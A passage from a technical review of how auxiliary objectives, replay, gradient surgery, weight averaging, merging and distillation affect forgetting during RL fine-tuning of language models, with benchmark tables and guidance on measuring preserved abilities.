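| ChartQA (charts) | 43.88 | 69.68 | 70.40 | 70.40 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 32.02 | 58.30 | 59.88 | 60.78 |
| MMMU (exam questions) | 38.67 | 39.44 | 39.11 | 42.44 |

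RECAP matched or beat the alternatives on every benchmark, without MoDoMoDo's compute-heavy trial runs. But no score fell below its starting point under any method, so this experiment tests learning rather than preservation. The starting score of 6% on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, is far below what guessing would give, so much of the rise must come from the model learning to answer in the expected form.

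Phan and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, but they trained four more models with other temperatures, window lengths or balances between $c$ and $i$. Those models averaged between 53.9 and 55.0 over the six benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for the default settings and 51.5 for uniform weights. Lowering the temperature to 1, which lets the weights spread much further, reduced the average to 54.0. All five RECAP runs scored higher than the uniform run, which is the best evidence that something in RECAP helped, since five lucky runs are less likely than one, although the single uniform run may have been unlucky.

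### Did reweighting protect the larger model?

The experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B tests preservation more directly. The main task used about 70,000 maths and image-reasoning questions. The general data combined about 321,000 RefCOCO examples of finding a described object in a photograph with about 66,000 examples of reading text in images. The RefCOCO reward was based on how well the model's bounding box overlapped the correct one, while the text-reading examples used ordinary next-token prediction. Training lasted 500 steps with 16 prompts each.

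Phan and colleagues compared RECAP with five alternatives. Reasoning-only training used no general material, and uniform replay drew equally from the three sources. PropMix drew from each source in proportion to its size, which gives about 70% RefCOCO and 15% reasoning. Coreset limited the general material to half the volume of the reasoning data. LwF (learning without forgetting) added a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$ to uniform replay, and the other runs had no such penalty.

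| Benchmark | Before RL | Reasoning-only | LwF | PropMix | Uniform | Coreset | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 65.13 | 57.58 | 65.08 | 66.80 | 65.18 | 64.82 | 67.24 |
| OCRBenchv2 | 39.49 | 38.55 | 39.56 | 37.60 | 38.06 | 35.49 | 39.72 |
| VizWiz | 50.82 | 62.45 | 53.12 | 57.05 | 54.05 | 63.76 | 61.97 |
| MMBench | 71.82 | 77.84 | 73.11 | 73.54 | 75.34 | 78.09 | 78.52 |
| AI2D | 67.62 | 74.97 | 73.93 | 75.32 | 76.43 | 79.92 | 78.21 |
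| MMMU-Pro | 25.55 | 33.87 | 29.59 | 31.39 | 31.91 | 31.91 | 34.15 |
| MathVista | 61.70 | 65.50 | 63.90 | 63.40 | 65.60 | 66.90 | 66.70 |
| MathVision | 9.54 | 24.87 | 18.42 | 21.05 | 22.13 | 23.36 | 25.11 |
| MathVerse | 26.29 | 40.74 | 33.98 | 34.75 | 36.07 | 37.58 | 40.83 |

Reasoning-only training lowered two of the nine scores. LISA, the object-locating test, fell by 7.6 points, and OCRBenchv2, which tests reading text in images, fell by 0.9. The other seven rose, including AI2D (questions about school diagrams), MMBench (general image understanding) and VizWiz (questions that blind people asked about their own photographs). The abstract's claim that general capabilities were forgotten therefore depends heavily on one benchmark in this table, LISA.

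Replay alone provided most of the protection on LISA. Uniform replay brought the score back to 65.18, closing 7.6 points of the 9.7-point gap between reasoning-only training and RECAP. This is not very surprising, because training on RefCOCO develops almost the same skill that LISA tests. PropMix, which drew far more RefCOCO examples, came within half a point of RECAP without any reweighting.

Replay did not protect text reading, even though the replayed data included text-reading examples. Uniform replay, PropMix and Coreset all ended with lower OCRBenchv2 scores than reasoning-only training. To save memory, the researchers had shrunk the images in those examples to at most 512 pixels on the longer side, so the model may have had little training on small print. Training it to imitate fixed answers may also have done some harm. The researchers tested neither explanation.

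Uniform replay also scored 8.4 points lower than reasoning-only training on VizWiz and 4.7 lower on MathVerse, and it averaged 51.6 over all nine benchmarks, against 52.9 for reasoning-only training. RECAP used the same sampling as uniform replay but recovered these losses and averaged 54.7. On MathVerse, it matched reasoning-only training with about a third as many reasoning problems.

It is hard to see how changing the weights by a few per cent could produce the eight-point gain over uniform replay on VizWiz. Small changes can grow in RL, because a slightly different model writes different responses and then learns from them. But changing the random seed has the same effect, and there is no reason for the resulting differences to favour one method. Without repeated seeds or error bars, the gain could be mostly luck.

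The final weights also don't match the gains very well. Accuracy and next-token prediction had the highest weights and formatting had the lowest. The reward for locating objects was in between, yet LISA improved by 2 points over uniform replay. The OCRBenchv2 score rose when the text-reading examples got more weight, which should have lowered it further if those examples had caused its earlier drop.

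A fairer test would train several models with uniform weights, several with RECAP, and some with weights fixed at RECAP's final values. If the fixed weights did as well as RECAP, adjusting them during training would be unnecessary. Without that test, the table is decent evidence for replaying related tasks but weak evidence for adjusting the weights. Coreset, which needs no adjustment, beat RECAP on AI2D, MathVista and VizWiz, though it was 4 points worse on OCRBenchv2.

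### Removing the conflict between gradients

Loss weights make a task's gradient longer or shorter, but they don't change its direction. Gradient surgery does. An established method called PCGrad checks whether the gradients of two tasks conflict, meaning that $g_A \cdot g_B < 0$, and if so removes the part of each that opposes the other:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\,g_B, \qquad g_B' = g_B - \frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert^2}\,g_A.$$

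In the earlier two-parameter example, the maths gradient was $(3, 1)$ and the instruction-following gradient was $(-1, 2)$. Surgery changes them to $(2.8, 1.4)$ and $(-0.7, 2.1)$. With half the batch from each task, maths now improves by 4.9 instead of 4.5, and instruction following by 2.45 instead of 2. If the maths gradient is six times as large, instruction following still improves by 2.45 with surgery, whereas ordinary mixing made it worse by 0.5. With surgery on two tasks, a small step along the combined gradient can't make either task worse. In real training this holds only approximately, because Adam rescales the step.

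*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* applies the method separately to each module of the network, such as the attention block in one layer. Two tasks may conflict in some modules and agree in others, and correcting the whole gradient can interfere with modules that had no conflict. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained on an equal mixture of maths and chat. The mixture did not include instruction following or general knowledge and logic, so those columns show the effect on untrained abilities.

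| Model and method | Maths | Chat | Instruction following | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 20.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama, surgery on whole gradient | 37.3 | 28.5 | 22.9 | 29.4 |
| Llama, surgery by module | 33.5 | 32.8 | 23.0 | 29.3 |
| Qwen, ordinary mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 22.1 | 36.5 |
| Qwen, surgery on whole gradient | 58.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 | 36.8 |
| Qwen, surgery by module | 60.0 | 50.6 | 28.2 | 35.3 |

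Gradient surgery by module raised the overall average by 4.3 points for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen compared with ordinary mixing. About two thirds of Qwen's gain came from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. Surgery by module scored only slightly higher overall than whole-gradient surgery, with averages of 30.2 against 30.1 for Llama and 44.9 against 44.2 for Qwen. The untrained abilities mostly did better with surgery than with ordinary mixing, but Qwen's general score fell by 1.2 points with surgery by module. These comparisons show less interference, but they don't establish that the old abilities survived because they don't include the models before RL.

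Phan and colleagues rejected gradient methods because they estimated that eight objectives would make training about eight times slower. The surgery experiments had negligible overhead. The difference probably depends on whether the objectives share examples. If every example has eight losses, the code must compute eight gradients for each one. In a mixed RL batch, each response usually belongs to one task, so the code can compute each task's gradient separately without processing any response twice, although it needs memory to store the gradients.

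Phan and colleagues compared the two approaches in a supervised test on indoor scenes, with three tasks for each image. They measured joint models against separate models for each task. The joint model was 5.6% worse with equal weights, 4.0% worse with PCGrad and 0.8% worse with RECAP. The best gradient method was 4.8% better than separate models, but gradient methods took about three times as long to run. RECAP is therefore a compromise between performance and running time in that setting, where the losses are also much smoother than in RL.

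Multi-Task GRPO's improvement term is a cheaper way to get some of the same information. For a small update $\gamma d$,

$$I_k \approx \gamma\, g_k \cdot d,$$

so a negative $I_k$ means that the update as a whole went against task $k$. The code doesn't need to compute each task's gradient to detect this, though a measurement from one step is noisy.

Both methods use more information than gradient size. In the experiments by Wu, Samanta and colleagues described earlier, sampling tasks more often when they had larger gradients mostly lowered accuracy. *ASTOR* (2026), a method for training one model on several kinds of coding task, instead estimates how useful each task is as training proceeds. It uses the estimate to set each batch's mix of tasks and the strength of regularisation for each task, so it can regularise a task more strongly as well as sample it more often.

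### Balanced progress is not preservation

A task may need more training even if the model is not forgetting it. Suppose that during a run, the model's score falls from 95% to 85% on translation, rises from 40% to 60% on maths and stays at 20% on logic puzzles. The table applies each rule to these figures. It uses $\alpha = 1$ for Chem-R's rule and leaves improvement out of Multi-Task GRPO's rule, which starts from equal shares. For RECAP, it uses the failure rate as the loss and assumes that the scores change between the two windows.

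| Task | Before | Now | Chem-R share | Multi-Task GRPO share | RECAP weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 95% | 85% | 11% | 30% | 0.92 |
| Maths | 40% | 60% | 30% | 33% | 1.11 |
| Puzzles | 20% | 20% | 59% | 37% | 0.97 |

All three rules give translation the least emphasis, although it is the only ability in decline. Chem-R's rule and the reward term in Multi-Task GRPO depend only on the current level, and translation's level of 85% is still the highest. RECAP uses the trend, but its convergence term responds in the wrong direction. Multi-Task GRPO's improvement term could correct this if $\lambda$ were small, because a declining task has a negative $I_k$.

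None of the rules can adjust for an ability that is missing from the run. It survives only if the training doesn't affect it or if training on a related task happens to help, as RefCOCO did for LISA.

A rule meant for preservation would compare each ability with its level before RL. It could set the weight in proportion to

$$d_k = \max\big(0,\; J_k(\theta_0) - J_k(\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta_0$ denotes the original parameters. In the example, only translation would get extra weight. The adaptive replay of Li, Galhotra and Cardie already works on this principle for individual stored solutions, using the fall in their probability. Applying it to whole tasks would require frequent tests during the run, and small tests would cause false alarms. With 100 prompts and a true accuracy of 95%, chance alone produces a standard error of about 2 points in each measurement. A rule that reacted to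 every fall of a point or two would therefore spend much of its effort on abilities that had not changed.

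## How can one tell whether an ability was preserved?

Suppose a developer adds translation practice to an RL run on maths problems, and the model finishes with a translation score of 63%. To tell whether the practice preserved the model's translation ability, the developer needs to know the model's score before the run, the score it would have reached without the practice, how much maths it learned in each case, and how much scores vary by chance.

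### Which model to compare with

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the pretrained base model measures how much ability was lost over all of post-training. Comparing it with the model that entered RL, usually an SFT model, measures the loss from the RL run. To measure what the auxiliary objective contributed, the developer has to repeat the run without it.

The same score can be a gain or a loss, depending on the baseline. On the zero-shot DROP test, InstructGPT with the text loss scored 12 points below GPT-3, about half a point below the SFT model and 2 points above plain PPO. On VizWiz, RECAP scored 11 points above the original model but half a point below the run trained only on reasoning.

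The run without the objective is the most important baseline here, but the developer also needs the starting score to see whether plain RL lost anything. The retention scores in the earlier comparison of reverse and forward KL combine the two baselines. Such a score works well when plain RL has lost 20 points, but if it has lost only one point, a small measurement error can make the score almost any number. This is probably part of why reverse KL got −340 in one experiment.

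Base models are also hard to test because they continue text, which doesn't always mean answering the question. *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a base model that continued a multiple-choice question with the wrong option, C, and then explained why C was wrong, as a textbook might. A grader that reads only the letter marks this as a failure, which makes any later gain look larger.

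### Comparing runs that learned equally much

An auxiliary objective that only slows learning will also appear to protect other abilities. Suppose plain RL loses one point in translation for every five it gains in maths, so by the time it has gained 20 points, it has lost 4. A run with an auxiliary objective gains 10 and loses 2, and its developer reports that forgetting has halved. But the plain run had also lost only 2 points when it had gained 10, so stopping it then would have worked just as well.

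This is easy to check, because training runs normally save checkpoints. The developer tests the plain run's checkpoints on maths and translation, finds the one that matches the protected run's final maths score, and compares the two translation scores. A more thorough test varies the learning rate and loss weight and compares Pareto fronts, as *RL's Razor* did for RL and SFT. The maths score should come from new problems, since the policy may have learned to exploit the training reward. Each method also needs about the same number of runs, because a Pareto front keeps only the best results and a method with more runs has more chances of a lucky one.

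In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found this kind of trade-off in practice. They trained seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on mixtures of general and legal or medical material, using SFT and DPO rather than RL. Regularising the whole model reduced forgetting but also reduced what the model gained from the training.

### Abilities inside and outside the auxiliary data

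If the auxiliary data include translation, the model's translation is unlikely to get much worse. To test the broader claim that an auxiliary objective protects abilities in general, a developer needs to measure abilities that the auxiliary data leave out.

Some of the held-out tests should be close to the practised tasks, as LISA was to the object-locating examples in RECAP's replay data, and others should be far from them. The distant tests also show whether the objective has moved the damage to abilities the model did not practise. If the auxiliary data come from several sources, the developer can leave out each source in turn. For example, if the sources are translation, summarising and reading comprehension, this takes three extra runs and shows how well the model retains each ability with and without practising it. A test no longer counts as held out once a developer has used it to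 choose the loss weight, as InstructGPT's developers did with SQuADv2 and DROP.

The usual benchmarks can miss large losses in ability. One model that Thede and colleagues tested, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data, improved by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. A developer who checked only knowledge and instruction following would have concluded that the model was intact. Thede and colleagues also list the abilities covered by 13 earlier studies of forgetting, none of which tested tool use, consistency over several turns, long documents or citing sources. Their own suite, which has about 19,300 test items adapted from 28 benchmarks, covers all of these, and running it takes little work compared with an RL run.

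### What can look like loss or recovery

A model's score depends on its ability, but also on the prompt, the length limit and the code that finds the answer in the response. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) encountered several of these problems in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, when they compared nearly 30 published models with the models they were trained from.

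Models pretrained further on code seemed to have forgotten a great deal when they were tested with questions in a chat format without examples. They often replied in code, with the answer somewhere inside it. Much of the loss disappeared when the prompt included a few solved examples, and Harmon and colleagues call this apparent loss "specious forgetting". In other cases, a model assigned the right answer to a variable and printed the variable, and the answer-finding code missed the answer.

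Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose training included GRPO, stood out most. It appeared to have forgotten the answers to 21.4% of the questions, but it often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. When the researchers used another language model to find the answers in the models' responses, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct stood out less, but the overall pattern across models stayed the same. Errors in finding the answers therefore explained some of the worst results, but not the overall pattern of forgetting.

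A test score can stay high because the auxiliary objective preserved the answer format, even if it did nothing to preserve the knowledge being tested. For example, if the auxiliary data consist of multiple-choice questions, the model continues to end its answers with a letter, so the grader can still find them. A developer can check for this by asking the same questions in a format that the auxiliary data don't use.

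RL on reasoning often makes responses longer, which can make a model seem to have lost an ability when it has only run into a test's length limit. If the test cuts off 12% of responses and counts them as wrong, the model can appear to lose up to 12 points. Phan and colleagues found that replaying general data shortened their model's reasoning, so a tight length limit would have made replay look more effective than it was. Reporting the shares of responses that were cut off or unreadable separately from the share that was wrong helps distinguish these problems from a lost ability.

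### Wrongly measured baselines

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examines seven widely discussed papers on RL for reasoning. Most of them reported a score for the model before RL that was well below the one published by its developers or independent testers. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the original model did when measured properly. Chandak and colleagues suggest causes for the low baseline scores, such as the wrong answer format, poor code for extracting answers, unsuitable sampling temperatures, short length limits and a lack of solved examples.

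*Spurious Rewards* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even when the rewards were random. It gave the original model's score as about 49%, but another group had measured 64.3%, and two other papers had found similar figures. The table shows how much the choice of starting score matters.

| Reward used in training | Gain over 49% | Gain over 64.3% |
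|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 9.3 |
| Random | 21.4 | 6.1 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 | 1.1 |

The last column assumes that only the original model was measured badly. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the trained models because, as far as they knew, the papers had not released them. A commenter pointed out that better testing might have raised every model's score by 15 points, which would leave the gains as reported. The criticism therefore shows that the evidence for these gains is weak, but the gains could still be real.

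Underestimating a model's starting ability also hides forgetting. If a model really starts at 64% but a poor test scores it at 49%, it can fall to 55% and appear to have improved.

### Lost, or no longer shown?

Even a correctly measured drop in a translation score may mean either that the model can no longer translate or that it can but doesn't do so in response to that particular prompt. Thede and colleagues distinguish between what a model can do when prompted ideally, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. Harmon and colleagues warn that their own measure of forgetting doesn't distinguish facts the model has lost from facts that are harder to elicit.

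The easiest check is to change the prompt. If adding a few solved examples restores the score, the model still had the ability, as with reading comprehension in the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT model. The original model should get the same examples, since they may raise its score too.

Sampling many responses can reveal abilities that prompting doesn't. Suppose the original model solved a problem in 60% of attempts and the trained model solves it in 10%. The trained model still has a 97% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, so it can still produce the solution. This test needs open-ended questions whose answers can be checked reliably, because random guessing on a four-option question finds the right letter at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time.

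A developer can also retrain the model briefly and see how fast the ability returns. Suppose the trained model has fallen from 70% to 40% on 500 factual questions, and the developer retrains it on 50 of them and tests it on the other 450. If it now scores 65%, most of the facts it seemed to have lost must still have been stored, because training on 50 different questions could hardly have taught them. The original model needs the same retraining as a control, in case the 50 examples mainly teach the test's format. This method is less conclusive for skills than for facts, since a few dozen examples may teach a simple skill from scratch.

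An ability that appears only after 32 attempts is practically gone for someone who types an ordinary request. Whether it is hidden or lost matters more to the developer, who may be able to recover a hidden ability with a better prompt or a little supervised fine-tuning.

### What averages hide

An average score shows only the net effect of answers lost and gained. To separate the two, Harmon and colleagues gave each model the same questions before and after training, then counted the right answers that became wrong (forgetting) and the wrong answers that became right (which they call backward transfer). The table gives some of their totals as percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing.

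| Trained model | Starting model | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| s1.1-7B (SFT on reasoning) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| INTELLECT-2 (RL, 32 billion) | QwQ-32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The average for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct would show a gain of about one point, even though the model forgot about one in nine of the answers it had truly known (8.0% of all answers, out of 69.7%). In mathematics it forgot 6.2% and gained 17.8%, while in a group of general-knowledge tests it forgot 23.4% and gained only 5.1%. Some of these changes may come from the prompts, because the base model saw solved examples and the instruction-tuned model did not.

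The correction is needed because a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one afterwards. If a question has $k$ options and accuracy is $a_{\text{pre}}$ before training and $a_{\text{post}}$ after it, the researchers subtract

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

from the share of answers forgotten. The first factor estimates the share of lucky guesses. With four options and an accuracy of 65% both times, this comes to 4.1%, so a raw count of 12% forgotten becomes 7.9%.

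This correction is probably too small when a model guesses a lot. The formula assumes that the questions a model guesses on before training are no more likely than others to be answered wrong afterwards, but in practice the model struggles with the same hard questions both times. In the example, a model that guesses at random would be guessing on 47% of the questions. If it guessed on the same ones after training, 8.8% of all its answers would go from right to wrong by chance. After the correction, 4.7% would remain and look like forgetting, even though the model hadn't changed.

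Real models are less random, because they tend to repeat the same wrong answer. The INTELLECT-2 figures suggest that the problem is small for strong models, since luck can't account for more than the 1.3% observed. Harmon and colleagues also tried a stricter method, counting only questions that the model answered correctly in two separate attempts before training and incorrectly in two attempts after it. Across their tests, this count correlated closely with the corrected figure. A simple extra safeguard is to test the original model twice and see how many answers change without training.

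### How much is noise?

If a model scores 65% on 500 questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{500}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points},$$

and for the difference between two independent runs it is about 3 points. A difference has to reach roughly 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and many of the losses and gains in this field are smaller than that. On a maths competition with 30 problems, a single problem is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that scores on such benchmarks also shift with the sampling settings, the prompt format, the random seed and even the hardware and software. It concludes that many recent claims of progress may be too optimistic.

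Giving both models the same questions reduces the noise, because only the answers that change contribute to it. If a share $F$ of answers is lost and a share $B$ gained on $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{F + B - (B-F)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose that on a 500-question test, fine-tuning changes 8% of answers from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then 1.7 points if the two models are compared question by question, instead of 3 if their scores are treated as independent. If about 15% of answers change, a test needs around 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point loss, and around 12,000 to detect a one-point loss.

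Adding test questions can't remove the variation between training runs. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds produce different models, so even a precise comparison of one run with another is weak evidence about the method. Repeated runs are needed to separate the method's effect from this variation.

Finding no significant drop is weak evidence that an ability was preserved, since a small test will usually miss a real drop. It is better to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, say 2 points, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. With a standard error of 1.7, even an observed change of zero doesn't rule out a loss of 2 points at the 95% confidence level. With many benchmarks, it is also easy to find a change that isn't real. If a model hasn't changed at all, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least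 one significant result.

### A minimal experiment

Comparing published models can't show whether an auxiliary objective works, because the models differ in too many other ways. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between SFT and RL models, but those models also differed in their starting points, subjects and amounts of data. A convincing test requires training runs that differ only in the objective.

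The first step is a pilot run of plain RL to confirm that it loses something worth protecting. After that, three kinds of run would be enough:

| Run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Plain RL | The loss without protection |
| RL with the auxiliary objective | How much of the loss remains |
| RL with a simpler remedy, such as a lower learning rate | Whether the objective is worth its extra cost |

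All three start from the same model and use the same main-task prompts. The developer spends the same effort tuning each, saves checkpoints, and runs the final version of each with three random seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across seeds, the difference between two groups of three runs has a standard error of 1.2 points. That difference must exceed about 3.4 points to be statistically significant, so the pilot should show a loss of at least 5 points on some ability, and detecting smaller losses takes more runs.

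The tests should cover at least two abilities that the auxiliary data train and two that they don't, with at least 1,300 questions for each ability and more than one question format. The developer should not have used any of these tests to choose the settings. The developer compares the runs at points where they score equally on new maths problems, looking at average test scores and at how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

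The objective has worked if the practised abilities decline clearly less than in both alternatives and stay within the acceptable loss from the starting model. If the other abilities also decline less, that is some evidence that the objective protects abilities more generally. If they decline more than in plain RL, the objective has protected some abilities but harmed others.

If each run takes 192 GPU-hours, the figure given earlier for one GRPO run on a 4-billion-parameter model, the nine final runs would take about 1,700 GPU-hours. The pilot and tuning would add to that total.

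## Do auxiliary objectives beat merging weights or repairing the model afterwards?

A developer has to choose an auxiliary objective before the run starts, without knowing what the run will damage. After the run, the developer can instead try a simpler remedy, either averaging the trained model's weights with the pre-RL model's or briefly training the new model to imitate the old one on the abilities that got worse. The few direct comparisons don't show that auxiliary objectives are generally better, and averaging takes so little compute that it makes sense to try it first.

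### Averaging the old and new weights

If $\theta_0$ is the model before RL and $\theta$ the model after it, the averaged model is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A weight that RL moved from 0.10 to 0.30 becomes 0.20 at $\alpha = 0.5$.

Averaging the weights can remove more of the damage to the old ability than of the gain in reward. Suppose the old ability peaks at $\theta_0$, the reward peaks at $\theta$, and each falls with the square of the distance from its peak. An average that gives $\theta$ weight $\alpha$ then keeps a share $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the gain and $\alpha^2$ of the damage. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it keeps 75% of the gain and 25% of the damage. At $\alpha = 0.8$, it keeps 96% and 64%.

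Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared weight averaging with many other remedies. They started from OpenLLaMA-3B after SFT on chat transcripts. Most of their experiments used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simple relative of RL. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, then trained by next-token prediction on the response to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation from French kept getting worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

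The alternatives to averaging weights included early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights or outputs, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. These all reduced forgetting but lowered the reward. Averaging had a better Pareto front between reward and forgetting than nearly all of them. In separate runs with PPO, it also balanced the two better than KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

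Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which they say reduced the alignment tax without hurting alignment. Under their formula, that would keep only a fifth of the change made by RLHF, or about 36% of the gain in the simple model above. They may have meant to give the pre-RLHF model a 20% weight, so it is worth testing both readings before reusing the number.

### Different shares for different layers

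The researchers also divided the network's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the old abilities. They attribute this to early layers representing things that most tasks need, such as word meanings. The old and new models may represent these somewhat differently, and a model that combines the two is less likely to fail. They prove a version of this for a simplified classifier, in which averaging helps more when the tasks are similar and the two models rely on different features.

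The researchers then gave each block its own share, $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$, while keeping the mean fixed. They chose the shares that made about 2,000 high-reward responses from the RLHF model most probable, which requires no data for the old abilities. AdaMerging instead fits the shares to a chosen task. When the researchers fitted it to reading comprehension, it did little for common sense.

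Averaging by block improved on ordinary averaging with all three training algorithms. Applied to Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained from Mistral-7B using SFT and DPO, it raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts the last one could be chance. But nothing got worse, and the method needed no further training of the model itself.

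### Why replay looked weaker than in InstructGPT

Lin and colleagues also tested replaying random pretraining text, using from a quarter to four times as many tokens as the 400 million in the alignment data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. This looks much less favourable to replay than InstructGPT's result with PPO-ptx.

Their suggested explanation is that the replayed text covered too little of the pretraining data. They give its share as 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another, although 1.6 billion tokens out of 1.2 trillion is about 0.13%. In any case, the accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on its size, not on its share of the whole. Bethune and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting in one run with about 600,000 tokens of old text. A sample of 1.6 billion tokens should contain plenty of ordinary English, though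 perhaps not much translation from French.

The choice of comparison probably matters more. InstructGPT's developers compared PPO-ptx with plain PPO and with stronger KL penalties, but not with averaging, so replay could have helped a great deal in both studies and still done worse than averaging. Lin and colleagues also measured the tax relative to the chat model $\theta_0$. Averaging moves the weights directly back towards that model, whereas training on pretraining text moves them towards the raw OpenLLaMA, which may be worse at answering questions.

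Their replay experiment also involved no RL. They ran rejection sampling until the reward levelled off, then went back to the starting model and fine-tuned it on the best responses mixed with the old text. Training on fixed responses may cause a different kind of forgetting from PPO. The replay may also have been too weak. They set its strength only through the amount of text, while InstructGPT also gave the text gradient a large weight. The units differ, so we can't tell which replay was stronger.

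Model size could also have contributed, since the text loss failed to restore some zero-shot scores in InstructGPT's smaller models too. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from small 2023 models and an algorithm few developers would choose today. They still show that a test of replay should include averaging as a baseline.

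### Merging specialists or training jointly

Recent work usually merges several specialists instead of averaging one model with its predecessor. If developers train a separate copy $\theta_d$ of the same model for each domain, they can add up the changes:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_0 + \sum_d c_d\,(\theta_d - \theta_0).$$

The alternative is joint RL on all the domains.

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, compared the two on four Qwen and Ministral models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One set of specialists covered maths, instruction following and database queries. The other covered agentic tasks in household chores, online shopping and database queries. The researchers also trained a single student to imitate the specialists, either by SFT on their successful responses or by on-policy distillation, in which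 the specialists score each token of the student's own responses. The table averages results over all eight combinations of model and specialist set. "Gain recovered" is the share of the specialists' improvement that the final model achieved. The last column covers benchmarks outside the specialists' domains.

| Method | Gain recovered | Change on other abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint RL | 98.6% | −1.1 |
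| Merging weights | 92.3% | −2.7 |
| SFT on specialists' responses | 97.0% | −3.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 97.4% | −2.5 |

Joint RL did best in both columns. Merging recovered 99.0% of the gains at 8 billion parameters but only 87.3% at 1.7 billion. It also did worse with the three agentic specialists, probably because their changes interfered more with one another. This is decent evidence that, in small models, extra rewards protect abilities at least as well as merging. But the differences on other abilities are small, and none of the joint runs included a loss meant only for preservation.

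Merging can also make up for severe losses in the specialists. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) merged five specialists based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images and text. Training had lowered the science and maths specialist's score for finding items on a screen from 51.3 to 15.9. The score for documents and charts had fallen from 71.8 to 56.6 in the specialist trained on general questions about images. The equal-weight merge scored 77.0 on both tasks and beat the original model in all five domains. Each specialist was trained with both SFT and RL, so RL may not have caused the losses.

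Merging doesn't always work this well. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), weight averaging recovered 74% of a specialist's gain in business understanding but only about a third of its gain in instruction following. Performance on general reasoning and agentic business tasks was worse than before merging. On those tasks, moving the weights towards the specialist's brought little gain, or even a loss, until they were nearly all the way there. The simple model above, in which half the change brings 75% of the gain, fails in such cases. A developer can detect them by testing a few values of $\alpha$.

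*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) found no significant difference between merging and joint RL on AppWorld, a test of tasks in simulated phone apps. But the trained models solved only 12% to 16% of 168 tasks and often differed by only one or two tasks, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The two specialist models also differed only in the difficulty of their training tasks, so merging had little to reconcile.

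### Repairing the model after training

In on-policy distillation, the current model answers a prompt and a teacher assigns a probability to each token of the answer. Let $q_t$ be the teacher's probability for token $t$, and $p_t$ the probability from the current model, called the student. The token then gets the advantage

$$A_t = \log \frac{q_t}{p_t}.$$

If the teacher gives a token probability 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is +1.10 and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are swapped, the advantage is −1.10. On average, this training reduces the student's reverse KL divergence from the teacher. To repair a lost ability, a developer uses the model from before the damage as the teacher and chooses prompts that exercise that ability.

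An auxiliary objective could have applied the same loss to the same prompts during the RL run. Repairing the model afterwards lets the developer first test what the run damaged, and redo a failed repair without repeating the RL. But this loss doesn't include the main reward, so the repair could undo some of what the model has just learned. Like other uses of reverse KL, it also can't bring back solutions that the model has stopped producing, so it is better suited to recovering suppressed abilities than lost ones.

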